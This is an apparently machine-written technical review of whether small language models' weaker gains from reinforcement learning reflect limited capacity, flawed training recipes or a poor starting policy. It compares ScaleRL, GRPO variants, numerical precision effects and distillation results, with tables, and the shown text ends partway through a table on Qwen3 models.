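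The best training settings also depended on difficulty. Two common penalties, one against drifting from the starting model and one against becoming too predictable, helped on the easy set but destabilized training on the hard one. The same problems can be easy for a 7-billion-parameter model and hard for a 0.5-billion-parameter one, so settings tuned on the larger model may be wrong for the smaller. The starting-policy explanation therefore overlaps with the one based on poor training, because a low success rate changes which settings work.

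### The token limit and the relative budget

A model can also fail because it runs out of room. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combine the length limit and the difficulty of a problem into one ratio:

ξ = H / E[T]

H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and E[T] is the average number of tokens the starting policy needs to reach its first correct solution. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a model that needs 2,048 on average has a relative budget of 2, while one that needs 8,192 has 0.5.

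The theory distinguishes three regimes. When ξ is far below 1, the model succeeds so rarely that the number of rollouts needed for reliable improvement grows without limit. When ξ is around 1, the model succeeds often enough to learn and can still improve a lot, so learning is most efficient. When ξ is large, the model already solves the problem easily and each round adds little. Wachi and colleagues interpret SFT and distillation before reinforcement learning as ways to shorten E[T] and move a model out of the first regime.

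They tested the theory on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The variation in reward, which GRPO needs, was negligible when ξ was below about 0.8 and levelled off between 1.5 and 1.8. When they then trained two of the models with GRPO under different token limits, accuracy after training rose sharply as ξ approached 1 and improved little beyond about 1.5.

This fits the idea that a shared token limit puts small models at a disadvantage, provided they need more tokens to reach a correct solution. But Wachi and colleagues varied the limit and did not compare model sizes. Poor results under a very short limit are also unsurprising, since few correct answers fit within it. Their theory assumes that a correct solution gets a higher reward the sooner the model reaches it, whereas most experiments on model size reward early and late solutions equally. Extending the theory to rewards that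 don't depend on timing remains an open problem.

### Models of the same size with different pretraining

If the starting policy matters more than the number of parameters, models of equal size should respond differently to the same training. The Llama 3 models that Tan and colleagues trained finished below their Qwen2.5 counterparts. At the largest size, Llama peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems and Qwen at about 59%. Qwen also led by about 6 points at 3 billion parameters, and its 7-billion-parameter model beat Llama's 8-billion-parameter model by about 7. These are final scores, so they don't show how much of the gap existed before reinforcement learning.

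*OctoThinker* (2025) compares Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B during reinforcement learning. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores improved on both easy and hard mathematics. Llama typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Without the Qwen results, Llama's failure might have been mistaken for a capacity limit at 3 billion parameters.

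*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that Qwen improved far more than Llama on the puzzle Countdown, and traces the difference to habits Qwen already had, such as checking its work, backing up after a mistake, setting subgoals and working backwards from the answer. When the researchers first trained Llama on text selected to display these habits, it then improved about as much as Qwen. This is strong evidence for the starting-policy view because the extra training changed what Llama had learned but not its size. However, the evidence comes from one puzzle, on which checking and backing up are especially useful.

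Bansal, Mohri and colleagues varied size and pretraining separately. They pretrained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied GRPO without SFT. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve more. Another 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained with 10 billion additional tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning, improved substantially more than either. A base model's success rate over several attempts predicted its score after reinforcement learning.

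This experiment supports the third view more directly than a comparison between Llama and Qwen because the researchers controlled the data and architecture. However, it compared only two model sizes, and they started at different success rates. The larger model's equal gain from a higher starting point could also mean that it learned better on the harder problems that remained.

Work on mid-training, an additional stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, suggests that the variety of solutions matters as well as the success rate. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models learned from several of their own solutions to each problem, written using different problem-solving strategies. Before reinforcement learning, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a higher average success rate than any mid-trained version, both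 in one attempt (18.5%) and within 64 attempts (51.4%). After reinforcement learning, the mid-trained versions generally did better.

That result is evidence against summarizing the starting policy in one number, and *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) adds to that evidence. In two 1.5-billion-parameter base models, it found that independent training runs tend to improve the same problems, and that earlier trained checkpoints predict these gains better than signals available beforehand. A starting success rate measures how often a model gets an answer right, but it gives little information about how many different solutions the model has or how easily training can strengthen them.

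### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

How much the starting policy matters depends on whether reinforcement learning can go beyond it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is large, pass@k includes problems that the model can solve but rarely does.

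Yue et al. (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, mostly at sizes between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

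A model that gets hundreds of attempts at a problem can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

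*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@k hardly moves. If training multiplies the probability of each correct solution by 1.2, a problem's success rate of 50% rises to 60%. This adds ten points to pass@1 but almost nothing to pass@256, because the model was already almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. For a problem with a success rate of 1 in 512, the same change adds only 0.04 points to pass@1 but raises pass@256 from 39% to 45%. Improving pass@k at a large k therefore requires making rare correct solutions more likely, but a small group of rollouts usually misses them.

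Later measurements disagree about whether the trained model falls behind its starting model when both get many attempts. In *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also conclude that training only makes existing solutions more likely, but their model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is a small expansion by Yue and colleagues' criterion.

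Other replies report that training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Part of the gain could be chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256 even if the model hasn't changed. Stronger evidence is that training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems that the model solved more often could lower it.

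Yue and colleagues suggested that tasks with many rounds of interaction might be an exception, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for other 8-billion-parameter models and for several algorithms, so training can expand the range of tasks that small models can solve too.

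Bansal, Mohri and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the SFT stage. In their 1-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the same checkpoint raised both. But Yue and colleagues also started their mathematics runs from base models without SFT and still found narrowing, so SFT cannot be the whole explanation. The two groups also used very different base models, and testing with 32 attempts is much less demanding than testing with 256.

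Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues try to reconcile the results in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). They find that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point and mostly improves problems it already handles well. Hard problems contribute more to expansion, but long training on them makes the model forget easier ones. This forgetting can hide the expansion in mathematics, where the base model has a lot to forget, but the expansion is visible on unfamiliar tasks, where it has less to forget. Their clearest demonstration used a small image classifier, because they could control which digits were rare in pretraining.

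The experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that part of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can add a skill is about the number of attempts. When the training games showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no run learned it with the standard number of attempts, and training made the switch even rarer. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The researchers estimate that an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer would take about 40 times the standard number. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving significantly on the base model can take exponentially many reward checks.

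If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, a trained model's pass@1 cannot rise much above the base model's pass@k at a large k. What a small model learned in pretraining would then set a low ceiling on its performance, and only new information, for example from distillation, would raise it. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k they plotted.

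Even on that view, most runs stop far below the ceiling. Across six algorithms, Yue and colleagues' trained models had a pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A small model could therefore improve a lot without gaining new abilities. If reinforcement learning can add abilities, the base model's pass@k is not a ceiling, and a low starting success rate mainly means that progress is slower and takes more compute.

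### Matching the starting success rates

The decisive test would compare models of different sizes on tasks where they start with the same success rate. If the starting policy decides the outcome, their learning curves should nearly coincide. If small models lack capacity, they should still level off at a lower success rate. If the gap comes from using the same learning rate for every size, it should shrink when each size has its own.

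Researchers would have to match the whole distribution of success rates across problems, and preferably pass@k as well, because the share of mixed groups depends on that distribution and not only on the average. They would also need to choose the problems with one set of samples and measure the starting rates with another, since problems that look equally hard in a few attempts may differ in further ones. Formatting can also distort the comparison. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, part of one model's gain came from learning to finish with a final answer, which would make a model that starts with bad formatting seem to learn quickly.

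One way to match the rates is to give each model its own problems, but the small model then gets easier ones, which may need fewer steps or less knowledge. Another is to keep the problems the same and change the models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this, using SFT to raise or lower a model's probability of giving the correct answer before reinforcement learning begins. This might teach a small model the answer without the reasoning behind it, so it would be best to run both versions of the test.

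Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have come closest to doing this. They repeated their experiments with models of 1.3, 10.7 and 85 million parameters, a 65-fold range. At every size, the expected number of successful groups predicted which runs would learn the skill, and size made no detectable difference to how many groups a run needed. Models of different sizes with the same expected number of successes therefore had about the same chance of learning the skill.

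The starting-policy view predicts this result, but the test required little model capacity. Even the smallest model could already play the games well before reinforcement learning began, and the new skill was a single simple rule. Take-off also measures only whether a run learned the rule, not how well it could eventually perform. The formula that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted across all their recipes did not reliably predict the results for a model size left out of the fit. The same comparison on competition mathematics or travel planning, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, would be far more informative about the gap that Tan and colleagues measured.

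## Whether better training raises the ceiling at a fixed size

The three explanations predict different results when researchers improve the training recipe without changing the model's size. A small model's ceiling should stay the same if it is a capacity limit, but rise if it is an optimisation artefact. Under the starting-policy view, the ceiling should rise with better pretraining, or with a recipe that finds rare successes the old one missed.

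This test can refute a supposed capacity limit more easily than it can confirm one. A single recipe that exceeds the ceiling shows that capacity did not set it, but even after many recipes fail, an untried one might still succeed.

### The ceilings that ScaleRL measured

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and arrived at a training recipe called ScaleRL. Most of their runs trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, after SFT on worked reasoning. They held back 1,000 problems, sampled 16 answers to each every 100 steps, and fitted their saturating curve to the average pass rate. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fits, when the score is often erratic.

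The experiments began with a recipe close to GRPO and changed one part at a time. The model's final layer produces the score for each possible next token, and computing that layer in a 32-bit number format raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

The loss function also affected the ceiling. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen past a set limit. Khatri and colleagues compared it with CISPO, which keeps learning from every token but caps the weight of each one, and GSPO, which applies the limit to whole answers. Both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling also depended on its upper limit, and was highest in a middle range of values.

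The values below come from longer runs with the finished recipe. Cmid is the compute at which a run has made half of its eventual gain. Scout is a larger mixture-of-experts model.

| Run | Fitted ceiling | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8 billion, answers up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 8 billion, batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
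| Scout, standard recipe | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both raised the ceiling but slowed early training. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the standard run had made about 70% of its eventual gain, while the run with longer answers had made only 12% of its own. Anyone choosing between them at that point would have picked the standard run, which had the lower ceiling.

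The batch-size result is better evidence against a capacity limit than the result from a longer output limit. A model that can write 32,000 tokens can carry out more steps with the same weights, so a longer limit may raise the best score those weights could produce, whereas a larger batch changes only how training searches for good weights. The increase of 0.035 also exceeds the 0.02 margin of error that Khatri and colleagues use, and it comes from the 100,000-GPU-hour run that levelled off near its fitted value.

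The baseline's ceiling of 0.52 is less certain because it is extrapolated from a short stretch of training. The comparisons that led to ScaleRL mostly lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 because too many answers ran past the length limit. Training with the baseline recipe might well have broken down before reaching 0.52.

### How rounding errors can hold down a score

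A number format can affect how well a model eventually solves mathematics problems because most training systems run the policy in two programs. A fast one generates the rollouts, and another computes the updates. Both hold the same weights and should give every token the same probability, but computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

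Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to the bfloat16 format. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can store is about 1.0078. In FP16, another 16-bit format, it is about 1.0010, so the steps are an eighth of the size. FP16 covers a much smaller range of numbers, but this matters less after pretraining has settled the typical size of the model's internal values.

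Small differences build up over an answer because its probability is the product of all its token probabilities. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the two probabilities for the whole answer would typically differ by a factor of about 2.7. With errors an eighth as large, they would differ by about 13%. Qi and colleagues found that FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

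The mismatch biases training because the update program treats the rollouts as its own samples when they came from a slightly different policy. In ScaleRL, the ratio between the two programs' probabilities also sets the weight of each token, so a rounding error can make a token count too much or too little. This could slow a run and also lower its ceiling. Once a model solves most of the problems within its reach, fewer groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, so the useful signal shrinks. If the error does not shrink too, progress can stop while the model still has room to improve.

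Qi and colleagues tested whether this happens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it only on the 1,460 competition problems that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should get close to 100% on them. With bfloat16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, and then collapsed. With FP16, training reached about 99%.

Before reinforcement learning, the format made little difference to the model, which solved 29.9% of the AIME 2024 problems in bfloat16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in a 32-bit format. The stall at 73% was therefore a failure of training. A model could reach 99% on its training problems partly by memorising answers, so that result is weaker evidence of how well it solves new ones. On AIME 2024, the best score was 39% with FP16 and 34% with the only bfloat16 method that stayed stable, a difference of one or two problems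 out of 30.

Rounding errors can make a small model look as if it has reached its limit, and they affect larger models too. Qi and colleagues found that with the more precise FP16 format, a 14-billion-parameter model learned much faster, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model became more stable and scored higher.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute that the number format is the root cause, reporting that more precise formats did not prevent collapse in their experiments. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the mismatch grew during training and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. Cutting the rate to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch. They designed a schedule that begins at the higher rate and starts halving it some time after the model's answers suddenly lengthen. This stabilized training and raised peak accuracy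 at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The number format and the learning rate are both training choices, so the question of capacity doesn't depend on which group is right. But Zhang and colleagues' result makes a good learning rate harder to find, because a rate that works well for a few hundred steps, such as Tan and colleagues' 10⁻⁶, may be too high for a longer run.

### Why removing one part of ScaleRL changes little

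After assembling the recipe, Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings all stayed within the margin of error, even when they removed the 32-bit final layer or went back to the DAPO loss, reversing changes that had made a large difference earlier. Most removals only made training less efficient.

The likely reason is that the components protect against the same problem. CISPO limits the damage from rounding errors by capping the weight that a wrong probability ratio can give to a token, and the 32-bit layer makes those errors smaller. Using either one therefore reduces the benefit of adding the other. Khatri and colleagues say the precision fix brings large gains with GRPO- and DAPO-style losses but makes little difference to the 8-billion model under ScaleRL. The increase from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore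 measures what precision adds to a fragile recipe and shouldn't be added to the gains from other changes.

Supporters of the capacity view can't attribute the ceiling near 0.61 that good recipes share to the limits of an 8-billion-parameter model, because the same model reached 0.645 with the larger batch. The real limit may be close to 0.645. An obvious way to check would be to combine the larger batch with the longer answers, but none of the long runs that Khatri and colleagues list does this.

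Their results also matter for studies that use a plain GRPO recipe for every model size. Khatri and colleagues warn in their conference slides: "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" If that holds for other models, even very long runs with Tan and colleagues' recipe might have measured the recipe's ceilings instead of the models' capacity.

### The comparison with a larger model

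Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and Scout's fitted ceiling was 0.10 higher with the standard recipe. This is strong evidence that the larger model was the better one to train, but weaker evidence about the effect of parameter count.

Llama 4 Scout has about 109 billion parameters in total but uses only 17 billion for each token. It is therefore about 14 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model by total parameters, but only about twice as large by parameters used per token. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues did not match the models' starting success rates. The saving in compute excludes the compute used to pretrain each model.

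Changing the numerical precision of one layer raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling by 0.09 in the early recipe, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between that model and Scout. If two groups had trained these models with different numerical settings, they could easily have mistaken the effect of precision for an effect of size.

### Thousands of steps with 1.5-billion-parameter models

Small models rarely get runs as long as ScaleRL's, but some groups have trained 1.5-billion-parameter models for thousands of steps. NVIDIA's ProRL recipe (2025) did so with many stabilizing techniques, including penalties on long answers and periodic resets of the reference model. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all of these and used GRPO with one fixed learning rate, groups of eight rollouts and a single stage of training.

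The table gives average scores on nine mathematics benchmarks. The starting models had already learned to imitate stronger ones.

| Run | Starting model | Steps | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 3,000 | 37.7 | 53.1 |
| JustRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,380 | 37.7 | 54.9 |
| JustRL | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 3,440 | 56.7 | 64.3 |

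He and colleagues report that both of their runs improved smoothly without a plateau, and estimate that the first used half as many tokens as ProRL. They did not fit a ceiling to either run, so 54.9% and 64.3% are final scores. The lower score clearly isn't the limit for 1.5 billion parameters, because the other model of that size did better. The two models were 19 points apart before reinforcement learning and 9 points apart after thousands of steps with the same recipe, so what a model learned beforehand still mattered.

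In JustRL, small changes to the reward had a large effect on where training levelled off. The basic recipe reached about 55% on AIME 2024. With a penalty for very long answers, the score levelled off at 50%, and with a more lenient answer checker as well, it levelled off at 45%. Outputs in the modified runs also became much more predictable, so these runs explored less. Each recipe was run only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but someone who had tried only the last recipe could have mistaken a plateau 10 points below the basic recipe's score for the model's ceiling.

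ProRL reached a plateau, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to get past it in *BroRL*. They continued training the model from step 3,000 in two runs, one with the original 16 rollouts per problem and the other with 512.

| Continued training | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
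| 512 rollouts | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 rollouts, the model kept improving on all three kinds of task. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a fundamental limit. The share of samples useful for training rose from 41% to 62%. This fits the starting-policy view, because larger groups of rollouts more often contain both successes and failures.

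However, the plateau moved only a little. The mathematics score rose by 1.3 points over the whole run, and at roughly equal compute the average advantage over training with 16 rollouts was 0.33 points. Liu and colleagues found that difference highly significant, but their test used more than 10,000 individual problems from one run of each method, so it doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. They also raised the learning rate to suit the larger batch (their scaling rule implies about 2.8 times the old rate), so the extra rollouts may not account for the whole improvement.

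A model can score higher after long training without being able to solve many new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counted problems that a starting model failed in all eight attempts and the trained model solved reliably. ProRL's second version and two other recipes designed to add knowledge each gained at most three such problems on the main test. Four of the five recipes for models with at least 7 billion parameters gained more than any recipe for a smaller model.

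A capacity limit would produce that pattern, but so could better pretraining in the larger models. Some of the difference also arose because the automatic checker rejected correct answers from larger models more often because of their form. Most of the 32-billion-parameter model's apparent gain disappeared when a more lenient judge graded the answers. Long training has clearly raised small models' success rates, but there is less evidence that it extends the range of problems they can solve.

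### Pretraining and the reliability of fitted ceilings

Pretraining can also change a model's performance ceiling without changing its size. Shen and colleagues fitted saturating curves to the results of their 20-million-parameter chess models, the only size for which they had enough data to estimate a ceiling. Checkpoints that predicted human games better after pretraining had higher fitted ceilings after reinforcement learning. Because the models were all the same size, limited capacity can't explain the lower ceilings.

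At larger sizes, it can be hard to tell whether there is a ceiling. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a curve with a ceiling and a line without one both fitted the observed scores well.

A stable fit is reassuring, but it does not show that the fitted ceiling is correct. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trained a model to prove theorems, and its fitted ceiling changed by only 1.1% when part of the data was left out. The paper still used the fit only as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling. ScaleRL's largest run is more convincing than most because it continued to twice the compute used for the fit.

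### Whether the gap shrinks when both models get the better recipe

If better training raises a small model's ceiling, the old ceiling was not a capacity limit. The gap between the small model and a large one is an artefact of the old training recipe only to the extent that the large model gains less from the same improvement. Testing this requires at least four runs, one for each model under each recipe.

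Khatri and colleagues came close to testing this when they removed the 32-bit layer from ScaleRL for both of their models. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without it, but the larger model, Scout, did worse. In the finished recipe, better precision therefore seems to have helped Scout more and widened the gap between the two. This may be because Scout is a mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues point out that in such models, small rounding differences can change which experts process each token. A dense model of Scout's size might not have benefited in the same way.

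Wu and colleagues tried several training recipes at each model size on travel planning, so the sizes can be compared using the best recipe for each. The table gives the percentage of successful plans for their smallest and largest models.

| Recipe | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward for both | 33.1 | 62.8 | 29.7 |
| Category reward for both | 30.1 | 58.9 | 28.8 |
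| Success-only reward for both | 33.8 | 60.9 | 27.1 |
| Staged reward for both | 34.9 | 57.0 | 22.1 |
| Best reward for each | 34.9 | 62.8 | 27.9 |
| Best reward or algorithm for each | 37.5 | 62.8 | 25.3 |

Choosing the best reward and algorithm for each model reduces the gap from 29.7 points under the dense reward to 25.3. Most of the gap remains, and the reduction could be chance, since single runs can vary that much. The gap is smallest, at 22.1 points, under the staged reward, which was the best reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the worst for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training both models with the same recipe can therefore understate the gap as well as overstate it. These are all final scores, so the gap between the models' ceilings could be different.

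A gap also remained between the two Qwen3 models for which Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately. The same AdamW rate suited both models, but settings don't always transfer that well. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the penalty for drifting from the reference model transferred fairly well from a proxy model to the target model, while the learning rate and the clipping limit, which affected performance more, transferred less well. Khatri and colleagues found that the clipping limit in the DAPO loss can change the ceiling, so a fair comparison of ceilings may require tuning the settings separately at each size, then training until performance levels off.

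## Whether a small model can hold a better policy than reinforcement learning finds for it

Distillation can test whether a small model can hold a better policy than reinforcement learning finds for it, because the student learns from a stronger teacher's solutions and doesn't have to discover them. If the distilled model scores higher than the same model does after reinforcement learning, its weights can hold a better policy. Tuning the reinforcement learning recipe shows only how far that method can take the model.

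If distillation beats reinforcement learning, the small model can hold a better policy than reinforcement learning found. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the model may lack capacity or may have learned badly from its teacher. A fair comparison needs the same base model, the same limit on answer length, and test problems that the teacher's solutions don't cover. Even then, the teacher provides information that the reward doesn't contain, so reinforcement learning might not have found the same policy with any reasonable amount of training.

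### Two ways to train the same model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the best-known comparison. DeepSeek trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The other had no reinforcement learning and was trained by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with the DeepSeek-R1 model.

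| Test | Reinforcement learning (%) | Distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

A better reinforcement learning recipe would probably have narrowed the gap slightly. *DAPO* (2025) started from the same base model and reached 30% on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO and 50% with its full recipe, in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. The full recipe's score was still 22.6 points below the distilled model's.

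DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on a dense 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on "underlying model capacity", but its other results make this doubtful. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the instruct version of the same model. The early failures therefore probably had more to do with the particular base models or the training than with size.

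The distilled model's score does not seem to come from memorized contest answers. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists its scores as 46.5% on AIME 2024 and 43.1% on AIME 2026, a contest held a year after DeepSeek released the model.

Distillation doesn't always need hundreds of thousands of examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1's answers to just 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. (Zero-RL is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.) The researchers did not filter the answers, although about 15% were wrong. A student model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from so few solutions, so it probably had most of the ability already. Li and colleagues conclude from similar work that a few demonstrations bring out strong behaviour only if the skill is already within the base model's reach.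 A small model that lacks the skill would need more than a few demonstrations.

### The Qwen3 comparison

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more closely matched experiment, which used two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. Both started from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained to imitate the outputs of larger models. One copy then went through reinforcement learning and the other through on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of a teacher model. The teachers for this stage had 32 billion and 235 billion parameters.

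| Test | Shared starting point (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | On-policy distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |

Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and distillation took 1,800. The distillation figure cannot include training the teacher, so distillation saves compute only for a developer who already has a stronger model.

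The starting point was the same, so neither pretraining nor the starting success rate can explain the difference. The 8-billion-parameter model could hold a policy that scored 74.4%, but a reinforcement learning run with ten times the compute ended at 67.6%. The table gives final scores, so a longer run or a better recipe might have closed some of the gap.

The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. The share of AIME problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% (2024) and 83.3% (2025) after reinforcement learning, and rose to 93.3% and 86.7% after distillation. Each year's set has 30 problems, so the gain is one problem per set, which is too small to show whether the claim is right.

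### Why a teacher finds what a reward misses

Both of Qwen's methods trained the student on text that it had written itself, so the main difference was the feedback. A success-or-failure reward answers one yes-or-no question about a whole rollout and can carry at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A reward based only on success or failure can provide at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the success rate is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when it is 1%. Wu and colleagues' travel-planning agents began reinforcement learning with success rates of 6.9% at 1.5 billion parameters and 19.7% at 7 billion, which limited them to 0.36 and 0.72 bits per attempt. The smaller agent could therefore get only about half as much information from each attempt.

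Thinking Machines Lab uses the same idea to calculate an upper bound on how much information about the reward an update can contain. The reward affects an update only through the advantage, because the rest of the update depends on the policy and the text it produced, which both exist before the text is scored. At any model size, an update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. A reward with partial credit can provide more information than one without it, up to log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B different values.

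A demonstration gives feedback on every token. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that, for answers thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning. The difference grows with the length of the task. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers attempts of more than a million tokens, for which a success-or-failure reward supplies less than one bit per million tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), AI labs cite this denser feedback as their reason for using on-policy distillation. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra this way with more than ten specialized teachers.

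However, much of the information in a demonstration is useless. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that SFT doesn't separate the features of a solution that matter from those that don't, so the model has to learn incidental wording along with the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over repeated samples. This may be one reason imitation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, SFT on mathematics raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score over eight contests from 17.8% to 36.0%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 39.9%.

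### Small Qwen3 models on Tan and colleagues' problems

DeepSeek ran its direct comparison at 32 billion parameters and Qwen ran its own at 8 billion, both well above the sizes at which people most often suspect a capacity limit. The evidence for smaller models is less direct. Tan and colleagues tested released Qwen3 models on the same 500 held-out problems as the Qwen2.5 models they had trained with GRPO. Qwen had used distillation to train all the dense Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters.

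| Qwen2.5 size (billions) | Qwen2.5 base after GRPO | Qwen2.5 instruct after GRPO | Nearest dense Qwen3 | Qwen3 pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.6 | 0.178 |
| 1.5 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 1.7 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.216 | 4 | 0.418 |
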